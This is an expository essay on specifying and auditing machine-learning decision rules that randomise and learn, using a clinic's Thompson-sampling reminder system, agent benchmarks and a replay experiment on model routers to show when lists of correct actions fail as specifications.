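# Specifying and Auditing Machine-Learning Systems That Randomise and Learn

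## Learned decision rules, their logs, and what an audit is

A decision rule, called a policy in machine learning, maps the information a system has to an action or to probabilities over the possible actions. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on below 19 degrees. Many organisations now use software to learn such rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Shops use learned rules to set prices, clinics to pick reminder messages, and employers to screen applicants. These rules are harder to check than a thermostat's because many choose partly at random and many change while in use.

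The usual notation for both kinds of rule is π(a | x), the probability that the rule chooses action a when the input is x. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) defines a policy this way. The thermostat is the special case where, for each input, one action has probability 1.

A rule is stochastic when it chooses at random, with stated probabilities, so the same input can get different actions. For example, an airport gate might randomly pick one bag in ten for a search. The same traveller with the same bag may be searched on Tuesday but not on Monday, and the gate has worked properly on both days. Designers of learning systems have a practical reason to randomise, because software that only ever sends one message collects no data on how well another would have done. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) adds that randomising helps people evaluate new rules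 later.

A rule is adaptive when its choices change in response to the data it collects while in use. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which software picked a daily text message for each of 29 diabetes patients. Electronic pill bottles reported whether the patients had taken their medicine, and the software used these reports as its score. It favoured messages about the harm of missing doses early on, then moved over the months towards messages about the benefits of taking them.

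The two properties can occur separately. The airport gate, for example, is stochastic but never adapts. Oralytics, an app that prompts dental patients to brush their teeth, has both properties. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe its trial with 79 participants in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Twice a day for 70 days, the software computed a probability of prompting each participant, then decided at random, with that probability, whether to send the prompt. Every Sunday morning it re-estimated the model behind those probabilities from all participants' data so far, so the decision rule changed weekly and stayed fixed between updates.

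### A clinic and four lines of its log

Suppose a clinic's system sends each patient one of two messages, A or B, to prompt them to attend an appointment. Of the patients who get message A, 60% turn up, compared with 70% of those who get message B. At the start, nobody at the clinic knows these figures, and the software does not contain them.

*The AuTOMATIC trial* (Currie, Totterdell and colleagues, 2026) used a real system of this kind to test twelve text reminders for childhood vaccination at 20 Australian clinics. Software assigned each parent to no reminder with probability 1/5 or to one of the twelve reminders with an initial probability of 1/15 each, and it revised the reminder probabilities as outcomes came in. After 9,993 parents, the trial still could not identify a single best reminder, which suggests that this sort of evidence builds up slowly.

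The imaginary clinic uses Thompson sampling, a learning method whose version for yes/no outcomes *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes. For each message the software counts s successes and f failures. It represents the plausible values of that message's true success rate by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which is flat when there are no data and narrows as they accumulate. It then sends each message with the probability, under those distributions, that it is the better of the two. The first four patients might go like this:

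| Patient | Input | Action | Action probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age 34, first visit | A | 0.50 | attended |
| 2 | age 61, returning | A | 0.67 | missed |
| 3 | age 45, returning | B | 0.50 | attended |
| 4 | age 29, first visit | B | 0.70 | missed |

With no data the two messages are level, so patient 1 gets A with probability 0.50. That patient attends, and A's probability rises to 2/3. Patient 2 then misses the appointment, which takes A back to one half. B's success with patient 3 lifts B to 0.70. (In this simplest version the software stores the input but ignores it when choosing. A cleverer one would keep separate estimates for, say, new and returning patients.)

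A table like this is a log, a record of inputs, actions and outcomes, ideally with the probability of each action. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a news website that records the reader's gender, location and time of day, the topic of the headline it displayed, the probability with which it chose that topic, and whether the reader clicked within 20 seconds. Analysts need the probabilities to estimate from one rule's log how another rule would have performed. They can't recover them from the actions alone, since lines 1 and 2 of the clinic's log both show an A even though the probability of choosing A was different in each.

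### The message the patient did not get

A log records only the outcome of the action taken. Patient 2 got message A and did not come. We cannot tell from the log whether message B would have worked, and better record-keeping would not help, because the clinic never sent patient 2 message B for that appointment.

This makes a log different from the labelled data people usually use to train and test software. If a photograph is labelled "cat", the label is enough to mark every possible answer, because "cat" is right and "dog" and "horse" are wrong. Strehl and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, draw the contrast for online advertising, where a search engine records whether the user clicked the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the user would have clicked any of the others.

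Suppose the clinic ran for years and measured both success rates exactly, at 60% for message A and 70% for message B. These rates don't determine how many patients both messages would work for, which might be as few as 30% or as many as 60%. So B works and A fails for somewhere between 10% and 40% of all patients. Patient 2 is among the 40% for whom A fails, and the chance that B would have worked for such a patient is therefore between 25% and 100%. More log lines of the same kind do not narrow that range. Inputs that predict who responds to which message can narrow it, though seldom to a single value.

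Averages are much easier to estimate. If a clinic chooses each patient's message by tossing a fair coin, the choice doesn't depend on anything about the patient, so in a long log the attendance rate will settle near 60% among patients who got A and near 70% among those who got B. This works only for actions that the system sometimes took. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for situations that would arise often under the rule being evaluated but arose rarely or never under the logging rule. Running the logging rule for longer doesn't help with situations in which it never acted.

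### Good decisions with bad outcomes

In line 4 the patient stayed away even though the clinic sent the better message, and in line 1 the patient came despite getting the worse one. Grading these two decisions by their outcomes would get both wrong.

That result is unsurprising when the success rates are this close. If one patient gets A and another gets B, there is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the A patient attends and the B patient misses, which makes the worse message look better. The chance of the reverse is 28% (0.7 × 0.4), and the chance of a tie is 54%. If a fair coin assigned the messages, the clinic would need roughly 350 patients on each for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

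People are poor at judging a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a well-known 1988 experiment with 692 participants. They read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. In some versions the man decided to go ahead, and in others his physician did. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, although the physician had the same information in both cases. Most participants thought that the outcome ought to count. Among those who said it should not, the gap was smaller but still present.

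Those participants' view has some merit. When an observer cannot tell what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is at least weak evidence of a bad choice, and a long series of bad results is strong evidence. A single result is very weak evidence, though. With hindsight, B was the better message for patient 1, but at the time there were no data, and a fair coin was as sensible as anything else. Anyone judging a decision fairly has to state whether they are using hindsight or what was known at the time. The same applies to anyone using a measure such as regret, which compares the results of the choices made with those of some alternative way of choosing.

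### The run, the rule and the learning procedure

"Did the clinic's system work properly?" can be a question about three different objects.

- **The run** is what actually happened: these patients, these messages, these outcomes. The four lines above are a short run.
- **The rule** is what produced the actions at a given moment. When patient 4 came up, the rule was "send B with probability 0.70, otherwise A".
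- **The learning procedure** is what produced the rule: start level, update the counts after every patient, and send each message with the probability that it is the better one.

A finding about one of these need not apply to the others, and a rule can differ surprisingly from the procedure that produced it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models by one procedure to predict whether people would reoffend, giving each model a different random subsample of the same training data. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another, whose prediction therefore depended on which model someone happened to pick. In a larger test with a different type of model, the predictions split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of the people in the data. Each model is deterministic, so the arbitrariness is visible only to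 someone who examines the procedure.

Common testing methods can blur the distinction between a training procedure and the model it produces. In cross-validation, analysts repeatedly hold back part of the data, train a model on the rest and score it on the part held back. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) points out that the resulting score describes the average performance of the training procedure. The particular model a firm then uses may do better or worse.

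Adaptive systems can make the gap permanent. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) studies a trial with two decisions per person. At the first, a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, which has no effect. At the second, the treatment lowers the score by 0.25. The software uses a common rule called ε-greedy: with a small probability ε it picks at random, and otherwise it picks whatever has looked best so far. After the first decision, any apparent difference between the options is noise, but the software acts on it anyway. With ε at 0.1, about half of all repetitions of the trial would go on to treat 95% of people and average −0.119 per decision. The other half would treat 5% and average −0.006. The average over all repetitions is −0.0625, which is close to neither result. Enrolling more people doesn't fix this, because extra data shrink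 the noise but leave it equally likely to favour either option. In the paper's simulations, results still varied between repetitions with 100,000 people in each.

The clinic is better off, because B is the better message and Thompson sampling will gradually favour it wherever it is used. Early on, though, two clinics with identical software can have quite different rules. If patient 1 had missed the appointment, the probability of choosing message A for patient 2 would have been 0.33 instead of 0.67. A verdict on a rule also holds only for a limited time, which for Oralytics is at most a week.

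### Specifications, audits and access

A specification is a statement of required behaviour that someone can check a system against. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of a flight-search site that promises to list the cheapest flights first. Formally, for any two flights at positions i and j in the list, if i ≤ j then cost(flight i) ≤ cost(flight j). One pair in the wrong order proves a breach, whereas no single line of the clinic's log could prove a breach of a requirement such as "send the message that works best".

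Writers on AI use "audit" more loosely. Li and colleagues use it to mean estimating how well a system would perform once deployed, with no pass mark. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, require criteria fixed in advance, and they count a firm's own auditors as well as outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and treats an audit as a systematic examination that gives others assurance about claims or standards. For systems whose builders have a stake in the answer, "audit" is most useful in a narrow sense, as a check against a stated requirement by someone who did not build the system. American carmakers, for example, publish fuel-economy figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits them. A measurement such as "attendance was 66%"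 becomes part of an audit when the requirement is "at least 65%" and an outsider checks it.

Auditors can have different levels of access to a system. With black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, like anyone who types a query into a search engine. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from grey-box access, which adds some internal information such as the probabilities behind a choice, and from white-box access, which covers the whole system. They add "outside-the-box" access to things like documentation, training data and deployment details. They argue that queries alone miss too many failures. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes not enough, but they defend it as the minimum every auditor should have, partly because it yields evidence that is clearly attributable to the system itself.

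An accurate log shows the probability with which the clinic's software chose B. An auditor with only black-box access could estimate that probability by submitting the same invented patient 100 times and counting the Bs. If the true probability were near one half, the estimate would be accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way, and only if the software did not update during the test.

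Anyone checking the clinic's system therefore faces three questions. What can serve as its specification, when nobody can list in advance which patient should get which message? What can the auditor learn from its log about how the system performed and behaved, when no line records what would have happened with the other message? If the system passes, does that support a claim about the run the auditor examined, the rule in force at the time, or rules the learning procedure has yet to produce?

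## Whether a list of correct actions can specify a decision rule

Programmers usually check software by writing down an input and the output the program should give for it, then running the program and comparing. A test of a function that squares numbers might pair the input 7 with the output 49. A long list of such pairs can serve as a specification, because anyone can check a program against it without knowing how the program works. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a table listing the message each recorded patient should have received.

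Software testers call the person or thing that supplies the right answers a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, it is a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may be undefined for some sequences. For a program that squares numbers, the condition output = input² is an oracle for every input. Most industrial software has no oracle this convenient, so a person has to judge each output. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

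An oracle can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Barr and colleagues write D for the oracle's verdict and G for the truth. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct (D ⇒ G), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G ⇒ D). The squaring condition is both sound and complete. A list with one answer per input is complete only if no input has another correct answer.

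In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which either have no oracle or have one that takes too much work to use in practice. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software-engineering research group, include among these the programs that people write to find an answer nobody has yet. The clinic's software is one of them, because the clinic installed it when nobody knew which message worked better and wanted to find out.

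Weyuker also observed that testers can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing site, illustrates this with the cosine of 72. Few people know its value, but all cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

### Can learned software have a specification?

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that machine-learned components have no specification in the traditional sense, meaning one that determines whether an output is correct for any input. Tax software has a bug even if it gets 98% of returns right, because each return is either right or wrong. Developers use machine learning to caption photographs because they have no rule for deciding which caption is right. Even where each answer is plainly right or wrong, developers expect a learned model to make some mistakes, so they judge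 it by its accuracy. Kästner and colleagues concede that ordinary software often has vague or unwritten specifications too, but they argue that engineers could in principle write one on demand, which they could not do for a learned component.

Berry reaches a similar view in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of stop signs. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is easy to write, but it doesn't give a procedure for picking out all and only those images. Berry concludes that the specification has to consist of measures, acceptable values for them, and facts about how people will use the system. A detector that raises many false alarms may be fine for collecting training pictures, because people can remove the mistakes afterwards, but in a driverless car it would cause needless braking.

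Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Specifications* that an unambiguous specification can describe a system that behaves at random. Their example is a standard model of a queue, in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and one server handles them at an average rate μ. With 8 arrivals an hour and a server who can handle 10, the server is busy λ/μ = 80% of the time, and a customer spends on average 1/(μ − λ) = half an hour in the system. Nobody can list the correct waiting time for each customer, but an engineer can check the averages over many customers, using confidence intervals.

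The two positions are compatible because Kästner and colleagues discuss the right answer to each input, while Stoica and colleagues discuss an exact description of behaviour. "Send B with probability 0.70" is an exact requirement for patient 4 in the clinic's log, although nobody can say which message, if either, would have brought that patient in.

Some benchmarks for AI agents include lists of correct actions. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as clicking buttons or running commands.) Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, collected over 16,000 tasks on Chinese phone apps. Annotators carried out each task and recorded every step. To test a model, the researchers give it the screenshot the annotator saw and compare its next action with the annotator's. A click counts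 as correct if it lands inside the box the annotator drew, a scroll if it goes in the same direction, and typed text if it matches exactly. According to Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, commercial evaluation tools from Vertex AI and LangChain can also check an agent's steps against an expected sequence.

Testing a system against a list of correct actions is easy and gives a number that anyone can reproduce from the same answers. Whether that number measures correctness depends on the task, and it commonly fails to do so in four ways.

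### When the rule has to be random

Suppose a port has two gates but only one inspector, and a smuggler can watch the gates for a month before choosing one. If the inspector stands at the north gate on odd dates and the south gate on even dates, the smuggler will learn the pattern and always avoid the inspector. If the inspector tosses a coin each morning to choose a gate, the smuggler has a 50% chance of meeting the inspector on any day, even knowing how the inspector chooses.

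A list of the correct gate for each date is a fixed rota. An inspector who follows it perfectly scores 100% but catches nobody who has learned the rota, while an inspector who chooses the gate by flipping a coin scores about 50%.

Randomising can be useful even without an opponent. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, study a system with two states that the decision-maker cannot tell apart. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, while the other action incurs a penalty of R and leaves the state unchanged. The action rewarded in one state is penalised in the other.

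A robot faces a door that opens by pushing from one side and by pulling from the other, but it sees only "a door". It earns a point each time it gets through and loses a point for each failed attempt. If it always pushes, it gets through at most once, because pushing fails from the other side, so its best possible score over ten attempts is 1 − 9 = −8. If it tosses a coin each time, it averages 0. If it alternates between pushing and pulling, it fails at most once and then gets through every time, for a score of at least −1 + 9 = 8. Alternating requires remembering the last action, so for a robot without memory, tossing a coin is the best of the three.

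Singh and colleagues show this with an endless sequence of rewards, each weighted γ times as much as the one before. The best fixed choice is then worth at most R − γR/(1 − γ), which is negative whenever γ is above one half, while the coin is worth 0. Since R can be any size, a fixed choice can be worse than the coin by any amount.

This argument for randomness is limited. Singh and colleagues note that when the decision-maker can see the full state, some deterministic rule is always among the best. Randomness helps when someone is trying to predict the rule, when the rule has too little memory to tell situations apart, or when the system still needs data on the alternatives, as the clinic's does. A table with one action per input can't specify a random choice in any of these cases.

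A randomised rule can even score badly against a list of its own actions. Suppose a clinic fixes its rule at "send message B with probability 0.70, otherwise message A", logs thousands of patients, and then runs the same patients through the rule again, treating the logged messages as the correct answers. The new choice matches the logged one when both are B (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are A (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so the rule matches its own log on only 58% of lines. A different rule that always sends B would match on 70%. Ranking the two rules by agreement with the log would therefore wrongly favour the second as the more faithful copy of the original.

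Recording random seeds would let the clinic reproduce each draw exactly, but it would not make the logged messages the only correct ones. A better fix is to put probabilities in the answer column instead of actions. The auditor then compares the listed probability of B, 0.70, with the probability in the log. If the log has none, the auditor counts how often B appears over many patients, because a single message cannot contradict a probability of 0.70.

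### When the right action depends on earlier results

The clinic could replace Thompson sampling with a simpler rule that sends message A to the first patient and message B to the second. Each later patient would get whichever message has the better success rate so far.

With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the first patient attends and the second does not. B's record is then 0 out of 1. The clinic stops sending B, so B's record stays at 0%, and A's success rate can never fall that low because it includes one success. After two patients, the clinic has locked itself into the worse message for good. Out of every 1,000 patients that follow, it can expect about 100 fewer to attend than if it had chosen B. (When the first two patients have the same result, which happens 54% of the time, the clinic can still end up stuck on A later, so 18% is a minimum.)

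It is hard to write a list that catches this fault. A list written with hindsight might give B as the correct message for every patient. Any procedure that tried A at all, including Thompson sampling, would then lose marks, although nobody could have learned which message was better without trying both. Another list might give whichever message had the better record at the time. The simple procedure would then get full marks from the third patient onwards, because no single line would show that it never tries B again.

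Thompson sampling would have recovered, because after one success for A and one failure for B, it still gives B a probability of 1/6 for the third patient. It would eventually try B again, and its estimates would improve. In the clinic's actual log, the third patient got B with probability 0.50. Both probabilities are correct for the same 45-year-old returning patient because the earlier results differ. A table organised by patient details can't hold both, since it has only one cell for "age 45, returning".

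### When several actions would do

Stoica and colleagues mention a driver who asks for the fastest route between two places when two routes take exactly the same time. The request is clear, and both routes are correct answers. If drivers chose between them by tossing a coin, about half of their choices would be wrong according to a list that included only one route.

The natural repair is to list every acceptable answer. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) formalise this in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* by giving each question a set S of acceptable answers and counting a mistake only when the answer falls outside S. They then study how well software can learn when it sees different amounts of S, as measured by regret, which here is the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in some fixed collection.

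One example has a collection of only three rules, none of which has to be perfect. If the learner sees a single acceptable answer after each question, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions, so it may never get close to the best rule. If someone also tells it whether its own answer was acceptable, its regret over T questions grows about as fast as √T, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero. If it sees all the acceptable answers each time, its total regret in this example stays below a fixed limit.

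These results are about learners, but an auditor with only one reference answer per case is missing the same information they are. When the system's answer differs from the reference, the auditor cannot tell whether it is wrong or also correct.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares experts' judgements of whether agents succeeded with the automatic rules that the benchmarks officially use. It covers 1,302 attempts by four language models at tasks on websites. In one task, a user asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the rule failed the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

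Overall, the rules accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts judged successful, and experts rejected 16.2% of the attempts that the rules accepted. The errors were uneven enough to reverse the ranking of two models on a benchmark called WebArena. Experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, while the rules gave them 25.6% and 29.5%.

The rules that Lù and colleagues tested mostly check where an agent ended up: its final answer, the content of a page, or the final web address. They don't compare each step with a reference. The study therefore shows that rigid matching of results rejects good work. Jia and colleagues overstate this slightly when they cite the study as evidence that evaluators penalise agents for leaving a predefined "golden path". Matching every step is stricter, since two agents can reach an identical result by different routes, so it probably rejects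 more good work.

Looser checks make mistakes too. Lù and colleagues also tried language models as judges, in 12 set-ups built on five models. These judges accepted more of the successful attempts, but about 30% or more of the attempts they passed were failures. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest.

A compromise is to specify some necessary stages and leave the rest open. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft several plans for a task and keeps the stages that appear in a majority of the valid ones. A graph shows which stages must come before which, and an agent may take any route that follows that order.

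This removes much of the rigidity, but a good solution may not need every stage that most plans share, so an agent that takes an unusual but valid shortcut could still lose marks. Shi and colleagues report that their scores separate different models at least 85% more clearly than scores for whole attempts do. This is useful, but it doesn't by itself show that the scores are right.

### When actions change later inputs

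A patient who attends because of a reminder will be a returning patient next time, so the clinic's choice to send the reminder has changed one of its own future inputs. This effect is small for the clinic, but an agent's inputs depend mainly on its own earlier actions. For example, the file it chooses to open determines what it sees next.

Step-by-step scoring ignores this. Suppose that in the third step of a phone task the annotator tapped "search" and the model taps "menu". The test records an error and then displays the annotator's fourth screenshot, as though the model had tapped "search". It does not measure whether "menu" would have led to the same place, or whether the model would have noticed its mistake and gone back. Qu and colleagues explicitly assume that the screens are fixed and that the model stays on the reference path.

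The second assumption rarely holds over long tasks. One dataset in the toolkit has tasks averaging about 15 steps. If a model agreed with the reference 95% of the time, independently at each step, it would follow the reference path to the end in only 46% of 15-step tasks (0.95¹⁵).

Qu and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a modified test that adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history it is given at the next step if the action matches the reference. If it does not match, the test uses the annotator's action instead. Across six models, scores from this version tracked success on live Android tasks more closely than the ordinary scores did. Six models is a small sample, and Qu and colleagues describe the method as an approximation that cannot replace live testing.

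### The Replay Gap experiment

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, August 2026) measured experimentally how quickly a log stops matching what would have happened. It studied routers, which are programs that save money by sending each request to the cheapest language model that can handle it. For single questions, developers can test a router by replay, which means collecting every model's answer to every question once, then looking up the answers the router would have chosen. This is sound because the router's choice doesn't affect the question. Developers now also use routers to switch models partway through an agent's task, where the choice affects everything that follows.

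Gonuguntla's agents tried to fix real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. The experiment used a small model with about 4 billion parameters and a larger one with about 14 billion, and it went as follows:

1. One model worked on a bug until it finished or ran out of steps, with a limit of 50.
2. The experimenter picked two points in that run, 30% and 70% of the way through.
3. At each point, software rebuilt the working environment from scratch by repeating all the recorded commands up to then. The repeated commands gave the same return codes as before in 99.99% of 11,702 cases, so the rebuilt environments were close to exact.
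4. From there the other model took over, with the same message history in front of it.
5. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point in another rebuilt environment.

Without the control, any difference between the new run and the log might come from chance variation instead of the switch. There were about 900 runs in all.

The main measure was the share of logged steps after the switch that the new run reproduced before its first different command. After that command, replaying the log means scoring decisions in a situation that did not arise.

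| Models | Point of switch | Same model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, then large | early | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small, then large | late | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large, then small | early | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large, then small | late | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, between 3% and 8% of the replayed states were valid. About three quarters of early switches led to a different command at the first step. When the same model continued, the first command differed in 35% of cases for the small model and 6% for the large one.

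The measure compares commands character by character, so an agent that lists a folder with a slightly different command counts as having left the path. Every later step then counts as invalid, even if the agent makes the same repair in the end. The figures are therefore better evidence of how soon runs separate than of how much the separation matters.

In the control runs, both models ran at "temperature 0", a setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word and so should repeat itself exactly. Yet the small model departed from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of cases, and the large model in about half. The two models were compressed to save memory by different methods, called FP8 and AWQ, and Gonuguntla attributes much of the difference to this serving setup. The design cannot fully separate the causes, because model size changed along with the compression method. Whatever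 the cause, an unchanged system can fail an auditor's replay of its own log.

Gonuguntla also tested whether a replay could predict the final result of a switch. The prediction for a switch to either the large or the small model was whether that model had fixed the same bug when working alone. These predictions were right in 98.6% of 356 cases, but predicting failure every time would have been right in 99.2%, because nearly every attempt failed.

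Only five cases involved a real or predicted success, and the replay was wrong about all of them. It predicted failure for three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five cases.

Five cases are very few, and they come from an unusual setting. The models were small, the budget of steps and text was tight, and the original runs fixed between 0% and 3% of the bugs. More capable agents might often reach a correct repair by different routes, in which case replay could predict results much better than it did here. Gonuguntla does not claim to have shown that replay ranks routers in the wrong order. The evidence on diverging steps is much stronger, because it rests on hundreds of comparisons and the pattern was the same in all six sets of runs. (Reweighting the log is the usual correction for a change of rule, but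 it has little to work with when two models differ from the first step.)

### A fixed function of the whole history

A good reply is that the clinic's software looks changeable only to someone who watches the patients and ignores the record. The full record so far determines the probability that the software chooses each treatment. For example, after one success for A and one failure for B, the probability of choosing A is always 5/6.

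For a system that learns, the rule π(a | x) becomes π(a | h, x), where h is the history of all earlier inputs, actions and outcomes. Pour and colleagues likewise define a learner as a function from past questions and feedback to probabilities over answers. A system that randomises and adapts is therefore as well defined as a squaring function and, as Stoica and colleagues say, can be specified without ambiguity.

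The reply also resolves some of the earlier difficulties, because a table can account for randomness if it contains probabilities, and for learning if each row includes the history. The kind of table people tend to build from a log still fails, because it pairs recorded inputs with single actions.

A table of histories would be enormous. Even if the clinic ignores everything else about its patients, each one can get either message and either attend or not, which gives four possibilities per patient. Ten patients can produce 4¹⁰ histories, or just over a million. Thompson sampling uses only the number of successes and failures for each message, which reduces these to 286 combinations of counts. In practice nobody would write those out, because a formula covers them all. No such shortcut is available for an agent whose history is thousands of words of text.

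A complete function can still specify bad behaviour. The procedure that gets stuck on A, for example, is also a fixed function of the history. An auditor could confirm that the clinic's software computes it correctly, and the clinic would still have an 18% chance of sending the worse message to every patient after the second. Checking that software follows a procedure is worthwhile, but somebody also has to justify the choice of procedure.

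### Where a list works

The failures suggest four conditions under which a plain table of inputs and actions is a good specification. The system should be meant to give the same answer each time it receives the same input. The recorded input must contain everything the right answer depends on, including any relevant history. Someone must be able to state all the acceptable answers in advance. The system's answers should not affect which inputs come next, or the tester should be able to present each input afresh.

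| System | Same answer every time | Input is enough | Acceptable answers known | Later inputs unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculator | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Detector of "no entry" signs | yes | yes | yes | mostly |
| Clinic's message software | no | no | no | mostly |
| Bug-fixing agent | not necessarily | only with its full history | rarely | no |

The sign detector comes from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which discusses a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a prohibited area. Pai observes that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong about a given image. This makes a labelled set of images a sensible test, even for a learned model that will make mistakes.

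The test then yields a failure rate instead of a pass. Pai defines the probability of failure as Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x), where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often that input occurs in use. If the detector fails on every image with strong glare and on no others, and 2% of images in use have strong glare, its failure rate is 2%. A test set in which 10% of the images have strong glare would give 10%. That estimate would be wrong even if every label were correct, because strong glare is more common in the test set than in use.

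This is also why the table has "mostly" in the detector's last column. A warning may make the pilot brake, which changes how often different images appear afterwards. The labels remain valid, because each new image still either contains a sign or does not. The problem is worse for a bug-fixing agent, because after an unexpected command the reference may contain no row for the agent's situation.

Even for the clinic, a list of correct actions can cover some requirements. A patient who has opted out of messages should get neither A nor B, and one who has cancelled an appointment should get no prompt to attend it. An auditor can prove a breach of either requirement from a single line of the log, regardless of what the software had learned by then or how its random draw came out.

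## Specifying by constraints, outcomes, regret or procedure

The clinic's opt-out rule is a usable requirement even though it doesn't determine which message anyone else should get. Stoica and colleagues distinguish describing what a system should accomplish from describing how to check its output. "Solve x³ − x = 0" does both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "Send the message that works best" gives an aim but no way to check whether a message meets it.

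Several kinds of requirement can be checked without knowing the right action for any patient, but each kind can be met by some useless or harmful system.

### Permitted actions

Let C(x) be the set of actions permitted for input x. The probability π(a | x) must be 0 for every action a outside C(x). The clinic's clause would read, "If a patient has opted out, the only permitted action is to send nothing."

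A single logged message to an opted-out patient can prove a breach. If the log also gives the probabilities of the actions the software did not take, an auditor can find a breach before it affects anyone, because even a 1% chance of messaging an opted-out patient violates the clause. An auditor who sees only the messages would miss that fault 37% of the time in a log with 100 opted-out patients (0.99¹⁰⁰).

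Stoica and colleagues mention a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot that agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. They suggest writing rules for a valid offer, such as a minimum price, and monitoring the chatbot's offers. A chatbot that refused to sell anything would also obey the minimum price, just as a clinic that never sent a message would obey the opt-out clause. Permitted sets are good for excluding actions that are wrong whatever happens next, but the specification also needs a separate requirement that the system do useful work.

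### Relations between runs

If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, it should also refuse the same person applying with a lower income. Anyone can check this without knowing whether the person deserved the loan. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, call such a requirement a k-safety property, where k is the number of runs needed to check it. The loan requirement needs two runs, and the opt-out clause needs one.

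Hoang, Sato and colleagues, in *Policing Functions for Machine Learning Systems*, give a general formula for two runs with inputs i₁ and i₂ and outputs o₁ and o₂:

m(i₁, i₂) ⇒ n(o₁, o₂)

If the inputs are related by m, the outputs must be related by n. If the outputs are not, at least one of them is wrong, but the test can't show which. Hoang and colleagues propose running such checks while a system is in use. A second program would alter each input, for example by sharpening a photograph of a traffic sign, and compare the system's outputs for the two versions. They worked out the design formally but did not measure how well it performs.

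A clause for the clinic might read, "If two patients differ only in surname, the probability of message B must be the same for both." The clause must refer to probabilities because two patients who each have a 0.70 chance of B will often get different messages. The software also must not update between the two runs, or the history would differ as well as the surname.

An auditor who can see only messages could ask the clinic to use the same random number in both runs. Suppose the software sends B whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its chosen probability. With a shared number, two patients with equal probabilities always get the same message, while probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 give different messages 10% of the time. With separate random numbers, the messages would differ 42% of the time if both probabilities were 0.70 and 46% of the time if they were 0.70 and 0.60, and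 the auditor would need a thousand or more pairs to tell the two cases apart.

Christakis and colleagues used shared random numbers to test software that lands a craft on the moon in a game. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time, so it should not make a successful landing fail. Because the engines behave partly at random, in each test they played ten games from the original start and ten from the easier one, with matching random numbers, and required at least as many wins from the easier start. This requirement is a 20-safety property because checking it means comparing 20 games.

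They wrote 30 properties in all, for models trained on six data sets, including credit applications, hotel reviews and COMPAS, a set of American criminal records. Their software generated 5,000 test cases for each property, and they repeated the process with ten random seeds. The software found violations of 24 properties.

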